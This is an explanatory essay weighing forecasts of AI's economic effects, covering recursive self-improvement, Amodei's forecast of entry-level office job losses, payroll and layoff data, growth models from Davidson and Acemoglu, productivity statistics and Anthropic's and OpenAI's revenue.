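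According to a July 2026 METR note, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by the economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues, formally models how AI may accelerate AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself. A model can state the condition for self-sustaining feedback precisely, as the comparison of *m* with *k* does in simplified form. Applying the model still requires measurements of how much each improvement helps and how fast research gets harder, and companies hold most of the data on both.

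If METR's central estimate from November is right, AI already speeds up progress at one leading company by more than half, which is hard to reconcile with the sceptics' view that its gains disappear in real work. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR also saw no sign that algorithms, data or chips for training and experiments would hold back progress over the next 12 months. However, it was not confident in this result, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

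But a doubled pace doesn't show that *m* is larger than *k*. Anthropic's old rate of progress already depended on computing power that grew every year. Suppose computing power triples each year. A company moving at the old pace has three times as much computing power after making a year's worth of progress. A company moving twice as fast makes the same progress in six months, when it has only about 1.7 times as much. Unless AI's help keeps growing fast enough to make up the difference, the faster company slows down again.

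METR has seen signs that some growth rates rose further in recent months, which would be evidence for a stronger feedback loop. But its public figures compare one year with the period before it, so they show that the pace changed and give little indication of how it will change next. If Anthropic's rate of progress kept rising through 2027 while its supply of chips grew no faster than before, Naam's position would become much harder to defend. If the rate stayed near twice its old level, AI research would be moving faster than almost anyone expected in 2024, but the explosion described in *AI 2027* would still not have begun.

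## The forecast that AI would eliminate half of entry-level office jobs

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said in an interview that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025).

The article appeared on 28 May 2025, so the forecast covers May 2026 to May 2030. The first date has passed without AI eliminating anything like half of entry-level office jobs, and the forecast remains open until the second. Amodei said only that AI "could" do this and gave no probability. On the loosest reading of "could", no outcome would prove him wrong, but he was urging the government to prepare, which suggests he thought it reasonably likely.

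The unemployment figure is easy to check because the US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the rate every month. It was 4.2% when he spoke, and it peaked at 10% after the financial crisis of 2008. The job losses are harder to check because no official statistic counts entry-level white-collar jobs. The nearest substitute is the number of people in their early twenties who work in office occupations. A grader also has to decide whether "half" means half of the jobs that existed in 2025 or half of those that would otherwise exist in 2030. Finally, the grader has to show that AI was the cause, since a banking crisis alone could push unemployment to 10%.

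According to Axios, Amodei and others expected employers to stop opening new jobs, then stop replacing people who leave, and finally replace their remaining staff with AI agents. If they are right, hiring should fall well before layoffs rise.

Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei repeated the warning in a January 2026 essay. Lichtenberg (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that by May he was "changing the narrative". In July Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, argued that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment. The 2025 forecast runs until 2030, so neither the change of tone nor McCrory's finding settles it.

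### Other forecasts of lost office work

In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. They and a group of machine-learning researchers first labelled 70 occupations by hand as fully automatable or not. An algorithm then learned which traits went with those labels, such as how much originality or persuasion a job requires, and used them to give each of 702 occupations a probability of automation. The 47% is the share of workers in occupations with a probability above 70%, which Frey and Osborne counted as high risk.

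The figure therefore describes what computers might become able to do, perhaps within a decade or two. Frey and Osborne did not estimate how many jobs would actually disappear, which also depends on wages, laws and whether customers accept a machine. Many readers still took the figure as a forecast of mass unemployment, and that forecast has been badly wrong so far. The United States has more jobs now than in 2013, and its unemployment rate has fallen from about 7% to 4%. The claim Frey and Osborne made is almost impossible to check, because nobody records which occupations computers could take over in principle.

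In February 2026, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, made a much bolder forecast. He told the *Financial Times* that within 12 to 18 months AI would fully automate most of the tasks that lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff do at a computer. That deadline falls between February and August 2027. His forecast was about tasks, so he could be right even if most of these workers keep their jobs, as radiologists have.

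The investment research firm Citrini published a fictional memo dated June 2028, in which American unemployment has reached 10.2%. In the memo, companies replace office staff with AI, the laid-off workers spend less, and falling sales push companies to cut costs with still more AI. Citrini presented this as a scenario rather than a prediction. In it, unemployment reaches the low end of Amodei's range almost two years before his deadline.

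### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence on entry-level jobs comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for other businesses. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed a fixed set of ADP's client companies from January 2021 to June 2026. These companies employed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. The paper ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could in principle take over, and split the ranking into five groups. Software development and customer service are among the exposed occupations.

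They then compared people of the same age. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 jobs the exposed groups started with, there would have been 110 if they had grown like the rest, but there were 89, which is 19% fewer.

By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Earlier versions of the study reported 13% and then 16%, but those figures came from a different calculation, so comparing 13% with 19% exaggerates how fast the gap has grown.

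Older workers show no such gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. Base pay followed much the same trend in exposed jobs as in others, although the data exclude bonuses and shares.

Companies hired fewer young people into exposed occupations, while the rate at which young people left those jobs fell at least as much as elsewhere, so the 19% doesn't mean that one young worker in five lost a job. This pattern matches the early part of the sequence Axios described.

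Some details point towards AI as a cause. Anthropic publishes data on whether people in each occupation use Claude mainly to do a task for them or to help them do it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly had Claude do the task, but did not fall in the same way where they used it for help. The drop was also larger in states that use Claude more. In the states with the heaviest use, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19%. But these are correlations, and heavy use of Claude may coincide with other factors, such as a large technology industry.

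### How much of the gap survives adjustment

Critics offered other explanations as soon as the first version of the study appeared in August 2025. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed interest rates, which had risen sharply in 2022. Others thought technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic and were now correcting the mistake.

Comparing workers within the same company can remove part of this problem. Suppose a software company loses customers and halves its hiring of young people in every kind of job. Many of them are programmers, so in economy-wide data the cut looks like an effect of AI exposure. If researchers compare young programmers with young sales staff at the same company in the same month, the company's bad year affects both groups and cancels out. The comparison can't remove a shock to one occupation that is unrelated to AI, such as one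 that reduces hiring of programmers but not sales staff at every company.

The within-company estimates for young workers are still negative, but their precision depends on which companies the researchers include. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a summary of the revised study, acknowledges that these estimates became more sensitive to technical choices after the researchers improved their data. They now report the simple comparison instead.

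They also tried adjusting for features of each occupation. The table compares 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed fifth, so its figures differ somewhat from the 19%.

| Adjustment | Relative fall in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
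| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three together | 8.0, not clearly different from zero |

Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the gap. Nor does removing computer occupations, which counts against the idea that the gap is entirely due to technology companies cutting back after a hiring spree. Adjusting for education, however, halves it, from 18 points to 9. Something else may have gone wrong for graduates, such as schooling lost in the pandemic. But AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range.

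The gap was also changing before ChatGPT. Young people in exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic. Their relative position rose by about 13 points by mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the boom, which was over by late 2022, but the remaining 17 need another explanation.

ADP's clients may also not be typical, since they are larger than most American companies and employ more people in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in a large Census Bureau survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points, but disagree on education, health care and public administration. Some of the young people missing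 from ADP's clients may therefore have found similar work at employers outside the sample. The evidence of a gap in office industries, the subject of Amodei's forecast, is stronger than the overall comparison suggests.

### Remote work as a rival explanation

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that working from home is the main cause of the fall in entry-level hiring. They studied 243 million new hires and 407 million online job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. According to Fortune (2026), the share of new hires who are early in their careers has fallen by 8 to 11 percentage points since 2019 in all four countries, and the number of entry-level hires has fallen by 14% to 29%, depending on the country.

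Most jobs that people can do at home are computer jobs, so they also tend to be exposed to AI. A study that measures only one of these traits will attribute to it some of the effect of the other. When Lambert and Schindler include both, the link between AI exposure and junior hiring becomes much weaker. Remote work could also plausibly hurt beginners because they learn partly by sitting near experienced colleagues, so a company whose experienced staff work from home has less to gain from hiring them.

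In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the Harvard economist David Deming points out that junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT was released. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes an analysis by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which found that companies were less likely to hire recent graduates into jobs that people can do remotely and that AI did not explain the rise in young graduates' unemployment.

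Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could using ADP payroll data, and found that AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires after controlling for remote work. They attribute the difference in results to the data, since Lambert and Schindler rely on online professional profiles and job advertisements. The two teams also define "junior" differently, one by age and the other by the seniority of the job.

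Jobs that are fairly exposed to AI but hard to do from home, such as bank teller, receptionist and filing clerk, offer the cleanest test of whether remote work explains the decline. In the ADP data, among jobs that can't easily be done from home, young people's employment grew more slowly in those more exposed to AI. Remote work is therefore unlikely to explain the whole decline, although it may well explain how it began. The two causes may also be connected. Deming suggests that remote work had already reduced junior office jobs to routine written tasks, which made them easier to automate.

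The broader figures for graduates don't settle the question. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, put unemployment among new graduates at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points. Employ America, an employment policy research group, notes that recent graduates had been doing increasingly badly relative to other workers for years before most employers used AI. Only 3.7% of American firms reported using it in September 2023. EPI, a labour think tank, found in *Class of 2026* (2026) that unemployment had risen for young people with and without degrees, and concluded that AI was probably not the cause. But people without degrees also work in jobs exposed to AI, which weakens that inference. Among occupations with few graduates, ADP's figures show employment falling in the most exposed jobs and growing in the least exposed.

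### Low unemployment and a stable mix of jobs

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026). Weekly new claims for unemployment benefits had just fallen to their lowest level in more than 57 years, and there were 1.09 job vacancies for every unemployed person.

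The unemployment rate makes the economy look somewhat stronger than it is, because it fell as the workforce shrank. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month. With more people retiring and fewer immigrants arriving, the country needs at most 40,000 new jobs a month to keep unemployment steady, compared with more than 150,000 in 2024. The same report describes young Americans as virtually locked out of the labour market.

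AI is also creating some jobs. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) reports that construction firms added 95,000 jobs and factories 101,000 in the first ten months of 2026, after both had cut jobs in 2025. It attributes part of this growth to data centre construction. These jobs may last only until the data centres are built, and junior analysts who can't find office work are unlikely to retrain for trades such as electrical work.

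Unemployment can stay low while people are forced to change occupation, so the Budget Lab at Yale looks for that separately. It measures how far the mix of occupations has moved since a starting date. If *s* is an occupation's share of all workers, the usual formula for such a measure is

*D* = ½ × the sum over all occupations of |*s* now − *s* then|

If clerks fall from 20% of workers to 15% and nurses rise from 10% to 15%, *D* is 5%, meaning that 5% of workers would have to switch occupations to restore the old mix. The lab's October 2025 report covered the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The mix was changing slightly faster than in earlier periods, but this had begun before AI came into wide use, according to the findings reproduced in beSpacific's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025). The lab found no relation between an occupation's exposure and its employment.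 A later report, quoted in Fortune (February 2026), called fears about AI's present effect on work "largely speculative".

This is good evidence against large losses across the whole economy, but weak evidence about beginners, because the measure ignores age. If a company stops hiring junior programmers and keeps more senior ones, programmers' share of the workforce can stay the same.

### How a large gap fits with low unemployment

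The ADP results and the national figures can both be right, because young people in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce. For example, a workforce of 10,000 might include 800 people aged 22 to 25. In the ADP sample, about 57% of that age group worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations in 2022, which would be 456 of the 800. Applying the study's growth rates gives the following results.

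| Workers aged 22 to 25 | November 2022 | June 2026 | June 2026 if exposed jobs had kept pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| In exposed occupations | 456 | 406 | 502 |
| In other occupations | 344 | 378 | 378 |
| Total | 800 | 784 | 880 |

The exposed occupations are 96 young workers short, which is 19% of 502 but less than 1% of the original 10,000. If all 96 were out of work and looking for a job, the unemployment rate would be about one percentage point higher. But some take other jobs, go back to college or give up looking, and none of them count as unemployed. If the rise were only a third of a point, it would be hard to notice in a rate that has moved by half a point in the past year for other reasons. The Yale measure would barely change either. If half of all workers are in exposed occupations, losing 96 of them shifts the mix by about half a percentage point.

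On the same numbers, halving the 456 exposed jobs would remove 228. If none of those people found other work, unemployment would rise from 4% to only about 6%. It would reach even 10% only if "entry-level" included many people over 25 or the losses spread well beyond entry-level jobs. A rate of 20% would require about seven times as many lost jobs as the 228. Amodei could therefore be right that half of beginners' office jobs will disappear but wrong about unemployment, which could stay below 10%.

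### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

AI has become a common reason that American employers give for job cuts, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks announced cuts.

| Period | Announced cuts | Attributed to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to November 2025 | about 1,171,000 | 54,694 | 5% |
| January to June 2026 | 443,604 | 101,743 | 23% |
| May 2026 alone | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
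| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

The 2025 figure for AI is from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025), and the half-year figures are from Financial Express' *US job cuts plunge 40%* (2026). Employers attributed more job cuts to AI in May than in any other month since the firm began tracking it in 2023, according to Fox Business' *AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month* (2026). The Business Times' *US firms announce fewest October job cuts in three years* (2026) reports that employers cited AI much less from August to October, and that by autumn "market and economic conditions" had overtaken it as the main reason for the year's cuts.

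In November AI was again a leading reason for job cuts, second to market conditions, according to Interfax's *Число увольнений в компаниях США в январе-ноябре упало до минимума* (2026). Folha de Pernambuco's *Nos EUA, cortes de vagas saltam 71%* (2026) quotes Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, as saying that makers of consumer goods and insurers now cite AI too, whereas earlier in the year it was mostly technology companies that did. This could be an early sign that AI's effects are spreading. Still, total announced cuts from January to November were 41% lower than a year earlier, largely because huge government cuts had raised the 2025 figure.

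The reasons employers give for layoffs are weak evidence of what caused them. Investors often reward a company for embracing AI, so a manager who has to cut staff after a bad year has a motive to mention it. CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* (2026) gives the example of the shoe company Allbirds, whose shares rose about 600% after it announced a move into AI. Companies may also cut staff to pay for chips rather than because software now does the work. Challenger says the money for those roles is going to AI, whether or not AI replaces the jobs. Other employers may avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity, so the count could be too high or too low.

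The count also includes announced cuts, some of which companies will spread over years or never carry out. Most importantly, it leaves out jobs that employers decide not to fill, which is how the ADP gap arose. The 101,743 cuts blamed on AI in the first half of 2026 equal only about 0.06% of the economy's roughly 160 million jobs.

### What the years to 2030 would have to show

Entry-level job losses are below any steady path to the level Amodei forecast. The table shows straight lines from the latest figures to his deadline, using the ADP gap as the measure of lost entry-level jobs. This measure favors his forecast because the gap had already reached about 15% shortly after he spoke, and AI may have caused only part of it.

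| Date | Employment gap for young workers in exposed jobs | Unemployment on the way to 10% | Unemployment on the way to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest figure | 19% (June 2026) | 4.0% (November 2026) | 4.0% (November 2026) |
| June 2027 | 27% | 5.0% | 6.7% |
| June 2028 | 35% | 6.7% | 11.2% |
| June 2029 | 43% | 8.4% | 15.8% |
| May 2030 | 50% | 10% | 20% |

The gap widened by four points in the 11 months to June 2026. At that pace, it would reach about 36% in May 2030 and 50% in mid-2033. Unemployment has been falling, so there is no upward trend to extrapolate. To reach Citrini's figure of 10.2% in June 2028, it would have to rise by more than six points in 19 months.

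Amodei could reply that he never expected unemployment to rise steadily. Axios describes employers holding back at first and then switching to AI "almost overnight", so unemployment below the table's figures in 2027 wouldn't refute him. But the later the switch comes, the faster unemployment has to rise. If it is still near 4% in mid-2029, it would have to rise by six points in 11 months. Unemployment rose faster than that in the United States in the spring of 2020, when the pandemic closed workplaces, but companies that replace staff with software first have to test it, connect it to their systems and win over their customers.

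More recent hiring data are mixed. The September edition of Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026), from a company that sells workforce data, reported a 29% shortfall in job advertisements for the occupations most exposed to AI relative to the least exposed, down from 40% in July. Advertisements vary a lot from month to month and don't always lead to a hire, but this gap would have to grow for the forecast to come true.

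Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* updates the payroll figures every month, so readers can follow the gap as the deadline approaches. Up to June 2026, companies had hired fewer beginners into exposed occupations without dismissing more of them, and experienced staff had hardly suffered. The most telling change would be a rise in dismissals in those occupations, along with a spread of the gap to workers in their thirties, which would mean that the last part of the sequence Axios described had begun.

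## Explosive growth or slow diffusion: forecasts for the economy

Amodei's forecast concerns jobs. Other forecasters have asked how much AI will add to economic output, and their answers are hundreds of times apart. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argued that the world economy could one day grow by more than 30% a year. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would raise productivity by about 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect the effects to be large but to take decades.

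### Growth above 30% a year

The world economy has recently grown by about 3% a year. At 30%, it would double every 2.6 years. Davidson considered such growth plausible before 2100 if developers build AI that can replace human workers across the economy.

Growth is normally much slower because a country can add machines faster than it can add people. In a standard formula for output,

*Y* = *A* × *K*^(1/3) × *L*^(2/3)

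*K* is the stock of machines and buildings, *L* is labour and *A* is the level of technology. Doubling *K* alone raises output by only 26%, because the same workers have to operate twice as many machines. If AI can do the workers' jobs, companies can add labour by buying computers. Doubling both *K* and *L* then doubles output, and part of the extra output can go into more AI.

The speed depends on how quickly the equipment earns back its cost. Take the extreme case where AI equipment does all the work. If the economy invests a share *s* of its output, each dollar of equipment produces *r* dollars of output a year, and a share *d* of the equipment wears out each year, output grows at the rate

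*s* × *r* − *d*

With *s* at 25% and *d* at 20%, growth is 5% a year when *r* is 1 and 30% when *r* is 2. Copying workers therefore produces explosive growth only if the copies are cheap relative to the work they do. Davidson expected AI to raise *r* as well, by doing research that improves technology. He argued that for much of history, more food supported more people, who had more ideas, including better ways to grow food. That loop ended when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, since a richer economy can always build more computers.

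In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI examined nine arguments against explosive growth, including regulation and shortages of physical inputs. They found such growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but thought high confidence in it was unwarranted. Epoch AI's GATE model, from 2025, simulates a loop in which investment in computing power lets AI do more tasks, which raises output and pays for further investment.

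The most serious objection to forecasts of explosive growth concerns the tasks that AI can't do. Machines took over most farm work, which once employed most people, yet farming is now only about 1% of American output. Food became cheap, and people spent their money on things machines could not make. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), and argued that essential tasks that are hard to improve can hold back the whole economy.

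To see how strict this limit is, suppose the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions, machines do the automated ones at no cost, and all workers move to the tasks that remain.

| Share of work automated | Largest possible rise in output | Yearly growth if it takes 10 years | Yearly growth if it takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 7% | 2% |
| 80% | 5 times | 17% | 6% |
| 95% | 20 times | 35% | 11% |
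| 99% | 100 times | 58% | 17% |

Growth above 30% requires AI and robots to take over about 95% of all work within a decade, including nursing and plumbing. Davidson's defenders can reply that his forecast already assumes this, since AI that can replace workers in general will do the remaining tasks as well. The disagreement is then about when such AI will exist, and a forecast of what will happen once it does cannot be refuted with economic data from 2026.

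### Acemoglu's 0.66%

Acemoglu relied on the growth-accounting result that when AI makes some tasks cheaper, productivity rises by those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average cost saving on them. He took his inputs from published studies and did not assume that AI could replace workers in general.

- Language models could affect tasks that make up 19.9% of the economy. Companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6% (0.199 × 0.23).
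- In experiments, AI cut labour costs on a task by 27% on average. Labour is a little over half of all costs, so the total saving is about 14.4%.
- 4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%.

He thought even this might be too high, because the experiments covered tasks with clear right answers, which are easier for AI to learn. Allowing for harder tasks lowered his estimate to 0.53%. Total output would rise somewhat more than productivity, by around 1% over the decade, because companies would also invest.

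Newer systems cast the most doubt on the 23%, which came from a study of when a company would profit from building a computer vision system for a single task. A company that uses a language model doesn't have to build a new system for each task. In programming, AI already writes about half of new code by the survey estimates above, so adoption has gone well past a quarter of the work in two or three years. The 27% is also in doubt, because it came from trials in which chatbots helped people write documents or answer customers, before agents could finish hours of work on their own.

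But even with more generous inputs, his forecast stays far below Davidson's. If companies used AI for every exposed task, the gain would be 2.9%. If the number of exposed tasks and the labour saving also both doubled, it would be about 11.5%, or 1.1% a year. That would be a big change for a rich country, but far from explosive growth. The formula counts only a single round of savings on existing tasks. It leaves out new products and faster science, which people who expect much more growth think will produce most of it.

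### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they still expect AI to matter. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products, and adoption by people and organisations. Invention can be very fast, but the later stages move only as fast as companies learn, reorganise and rewrite their rules. Factories were slow to benefit from electricity because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it.

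"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that adoption will be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of its examples is a tool that the health-records company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested the tool, it missed two-thirds of cases.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust counts of users as a measure of how fast AI is being adopted. In August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If it saved a quarter of the time in those hours, labour productivity would rise by 0.125% to 0.875%.

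*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint article by proponents of both forecasts, appeared in November 2025. Both sides agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, and that strong AGI, if it came soon, would not be normal. They also agreed that models may saturate most existing benchmarks and still fail at mundane tasks. They still disagree, mainly about how soon strong AGI will come and how quickly it would change the world. Both forecasts allow for modest economic effects at this stage, so they are hard to tell apart using data from 2026.

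### Productivity has not sped up

Official US figures show decent growth in output per hour at nonfarm businesses, but that growth did not speed up as AI improved. If AI were already making the economy much more efficient, workers would be producing more per hour.

| Period | Yearly growth in output per hour |
|---|---|
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| 2024 | 3.2% |
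| 2025 | 2.3% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

The long-run averages come from The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), and the revised figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), a Polish report on wages and inflation. The figure in the last row also appears in the headline of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The 3.6% gain reported in other headlines is an annualized rate for the third quarter alone.

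Productivity has grown 0.7 percentage points a year faster since late 2019 than in the previous business cycle. AI could explain part of the increase, but the faster period began three years before ChatGPT was released. Productivity also grew faster in 2024, when AI agents could do very little, than in 2025 or the year to autumn 2026.

These figures can't confirm or refute Acemoglu's estimate. In November the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its figure for the second quarter from 1.4% to 2.1%, a revision about ten times the yearly effect he forecast. Other changes in the economy could also hide a gain of half a point a year, which is far above his estimate.

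If AI replaces workers, a growing share of income should go to the owners of equipment. The Tribune reports that labour's share of output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. This fits the explosive-growth models, but the share was falling long before language models existed, and full replacement would push it towards zero.

### Building AI and using it

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest in three years, according to Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026). Quarterly growth varies too much for one quarter to show a trend. Growth was 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025, according to figures in Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, reported forecasts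 of 2.9% growth for the final quarter of 2026.

Much of the summer's growth came from building AI. The government's first estimate showed investment in information-processing equipment rising at an annual rate of 37.4% and investment in software at 9.6%, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). The National Memo's commentary *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* calls investment growth "almost entirely an AI story". It notes that investment in buildings other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025, and attributes part of the rise in consumer spending to people whose shares had gained value in the AI boom.

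Building data centres adds to GDP (the total value of what a country produces) even if nobody finds a good use for them. The construction is evidence that investors believe the forecasts of rapid change, but it is little help in judging whether those forecasts are right.

Imports make AI's contribution to growth hard to calculate. When an American company buys $1 billion of foreign chips, investment rises by $1 billion, but statisticians subtract $1 billion of imports because the chips weren't made in America. The purchase therefore adds nothing to GDP, and counting only the investment exaggerates AI's contribution. Kommersant, a Russian newspaper, made the opposite mistake by counting only the imports. It used an estimate that AI equipment imports had taken 1.5 points off third-quarter growth to conclude that AI was slowing the economy.

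余's *AI拉動效應放緩 第3季對美國GDP貢獻度創今年最低*, a Chinese summary of a *Barron's* analysis, reports that AI-related investment made up 37% of American growth in the first nine months of 2025. The economy grew by 2.1%, and would have grown by about 1.5% without that investment. The analysis counts all software and all research and development, much of which has nothing to do with AI, and does not appear to subtract imported equipment, so the true contribution was probably smaller.

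Revisions to software prices can change estimates of economic growth. The US government's first estimate of third-quarter growth was 3.4%. According to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026), software led the upward revision to investment, mainly because statisticians had revised their figures for software prices. If prices rose less than they had thought, the same spending counts as more software. The next estimate is due on 23 December.

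### More companies use AI, but fewer report a profit from it

The Census Bureau regularly asks American companies whether they use AI. The share that said yes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). If the share kept rising at that pace, it would reach half of all companies in spring 2031. That is faster than electricity spread through factories but much slower than AI's test scores have risen. The survey gives a company with five employees the same weight as one with 50,000, and it doesn't distinguish between companies that use AI only to draft emails and those that have rebuilt their business around it.

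Large companies have gone further. McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Profit may understate the gains from AI, since competition may pass them on to customers and new systems cost money before they save any. Still, if agents were already replacing much paid work, more companies should have reported an effect on profit.

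Research on software developers suggests that AI's productivity gains shrink between writing code and releasing software. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads. MIT Sloan describes the work in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). At the highest estimate, each release takes more than twice as much coding activity as before. Some of the extra coding may improve the software. But someone still has to decide what to build, test it and find people who want it, and AI speeds up those steps much less.

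Download figures may exaggerate the problem, because companies write a great deal of software for their own use and never release it. Even so, as in the table of automated shares above, a very large gain at one stage has become a small gain in the finished product, here in the occupation that adopted AI first.

### Revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies' revenue has grown far faster than anything in the national accounts. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) give Anthropic's booked revenue from the prospectus it amended in November 2026. The amounts for 2024 and early 2026 are calculated from those figures. Anthropic's run rates are from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026).

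| Period | Anthropic, booked revenue | Anthropic, run rate | OpenAI, annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | | $6 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $9 billion at year end | Over $20 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $4.73 billion | | |
| April to June 2026 | $11.56 billion | $47 billion in late May | |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | | Over $40 billion in August, perhaps near $70 billion in late September |

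OpenAI's figures are less reliable. Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* (2025) reported that Altman expected $20 billion by the end of 2025, and the company's finance chief later said it had passed that. The figure of nearly $70 billion comes from unnamed sources quoted by Axios, weeks after another report of just over $40 billion. The two companies also count revenue differently. Futurum Group warns that Anthropic reports sales gross, which makes its revenue look larger than if it reported net, as some companies do. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for Claude and the provider keeps $20, gross reporting counts $100 and net reporting counts $80.

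Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company's revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Revenue doubles in a little over two months at the first rate and in about five and a half months at the second.

Even these sums are small compared with the whole economy. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue works out to $68 billion a year, about 0.2% of the American economy's annual output of more than $30 trillion, and some of its customers are abroad. The revenue is also concentrated. Sacra, an investment research site, reports that 74% of it over the past year came from about 11,900 customers, while some 40 million smaller customers paid the rest, roughly $230 each. The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A few thousand companies that spend heavily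 on programming tools can produce this growth even if most workplaces change little.

Anthropic's revenue measures what its customers spend on AI, not what they gain from it. If a law firm pays $1 million for AI and gives the same advice with the same staff, Anthropic earns $1 million and the country is no more productive. Revenue can also understate the benefit, because customers may gain far more than they pay. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, Nolan reports, and its customers kept that money.

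Anthropic's accounts allow a small test of the explosive-growth loop, in which AI's output pays for more AI. The company spent $17.5 billion on operations in the third quarter, slightly more than its revenue, and much of that went on computing. It has also committed to spending about $895 billion, or some 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. For now, investors have to cover the difference. They provided a record $81.3 billion when the company listed its shares in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

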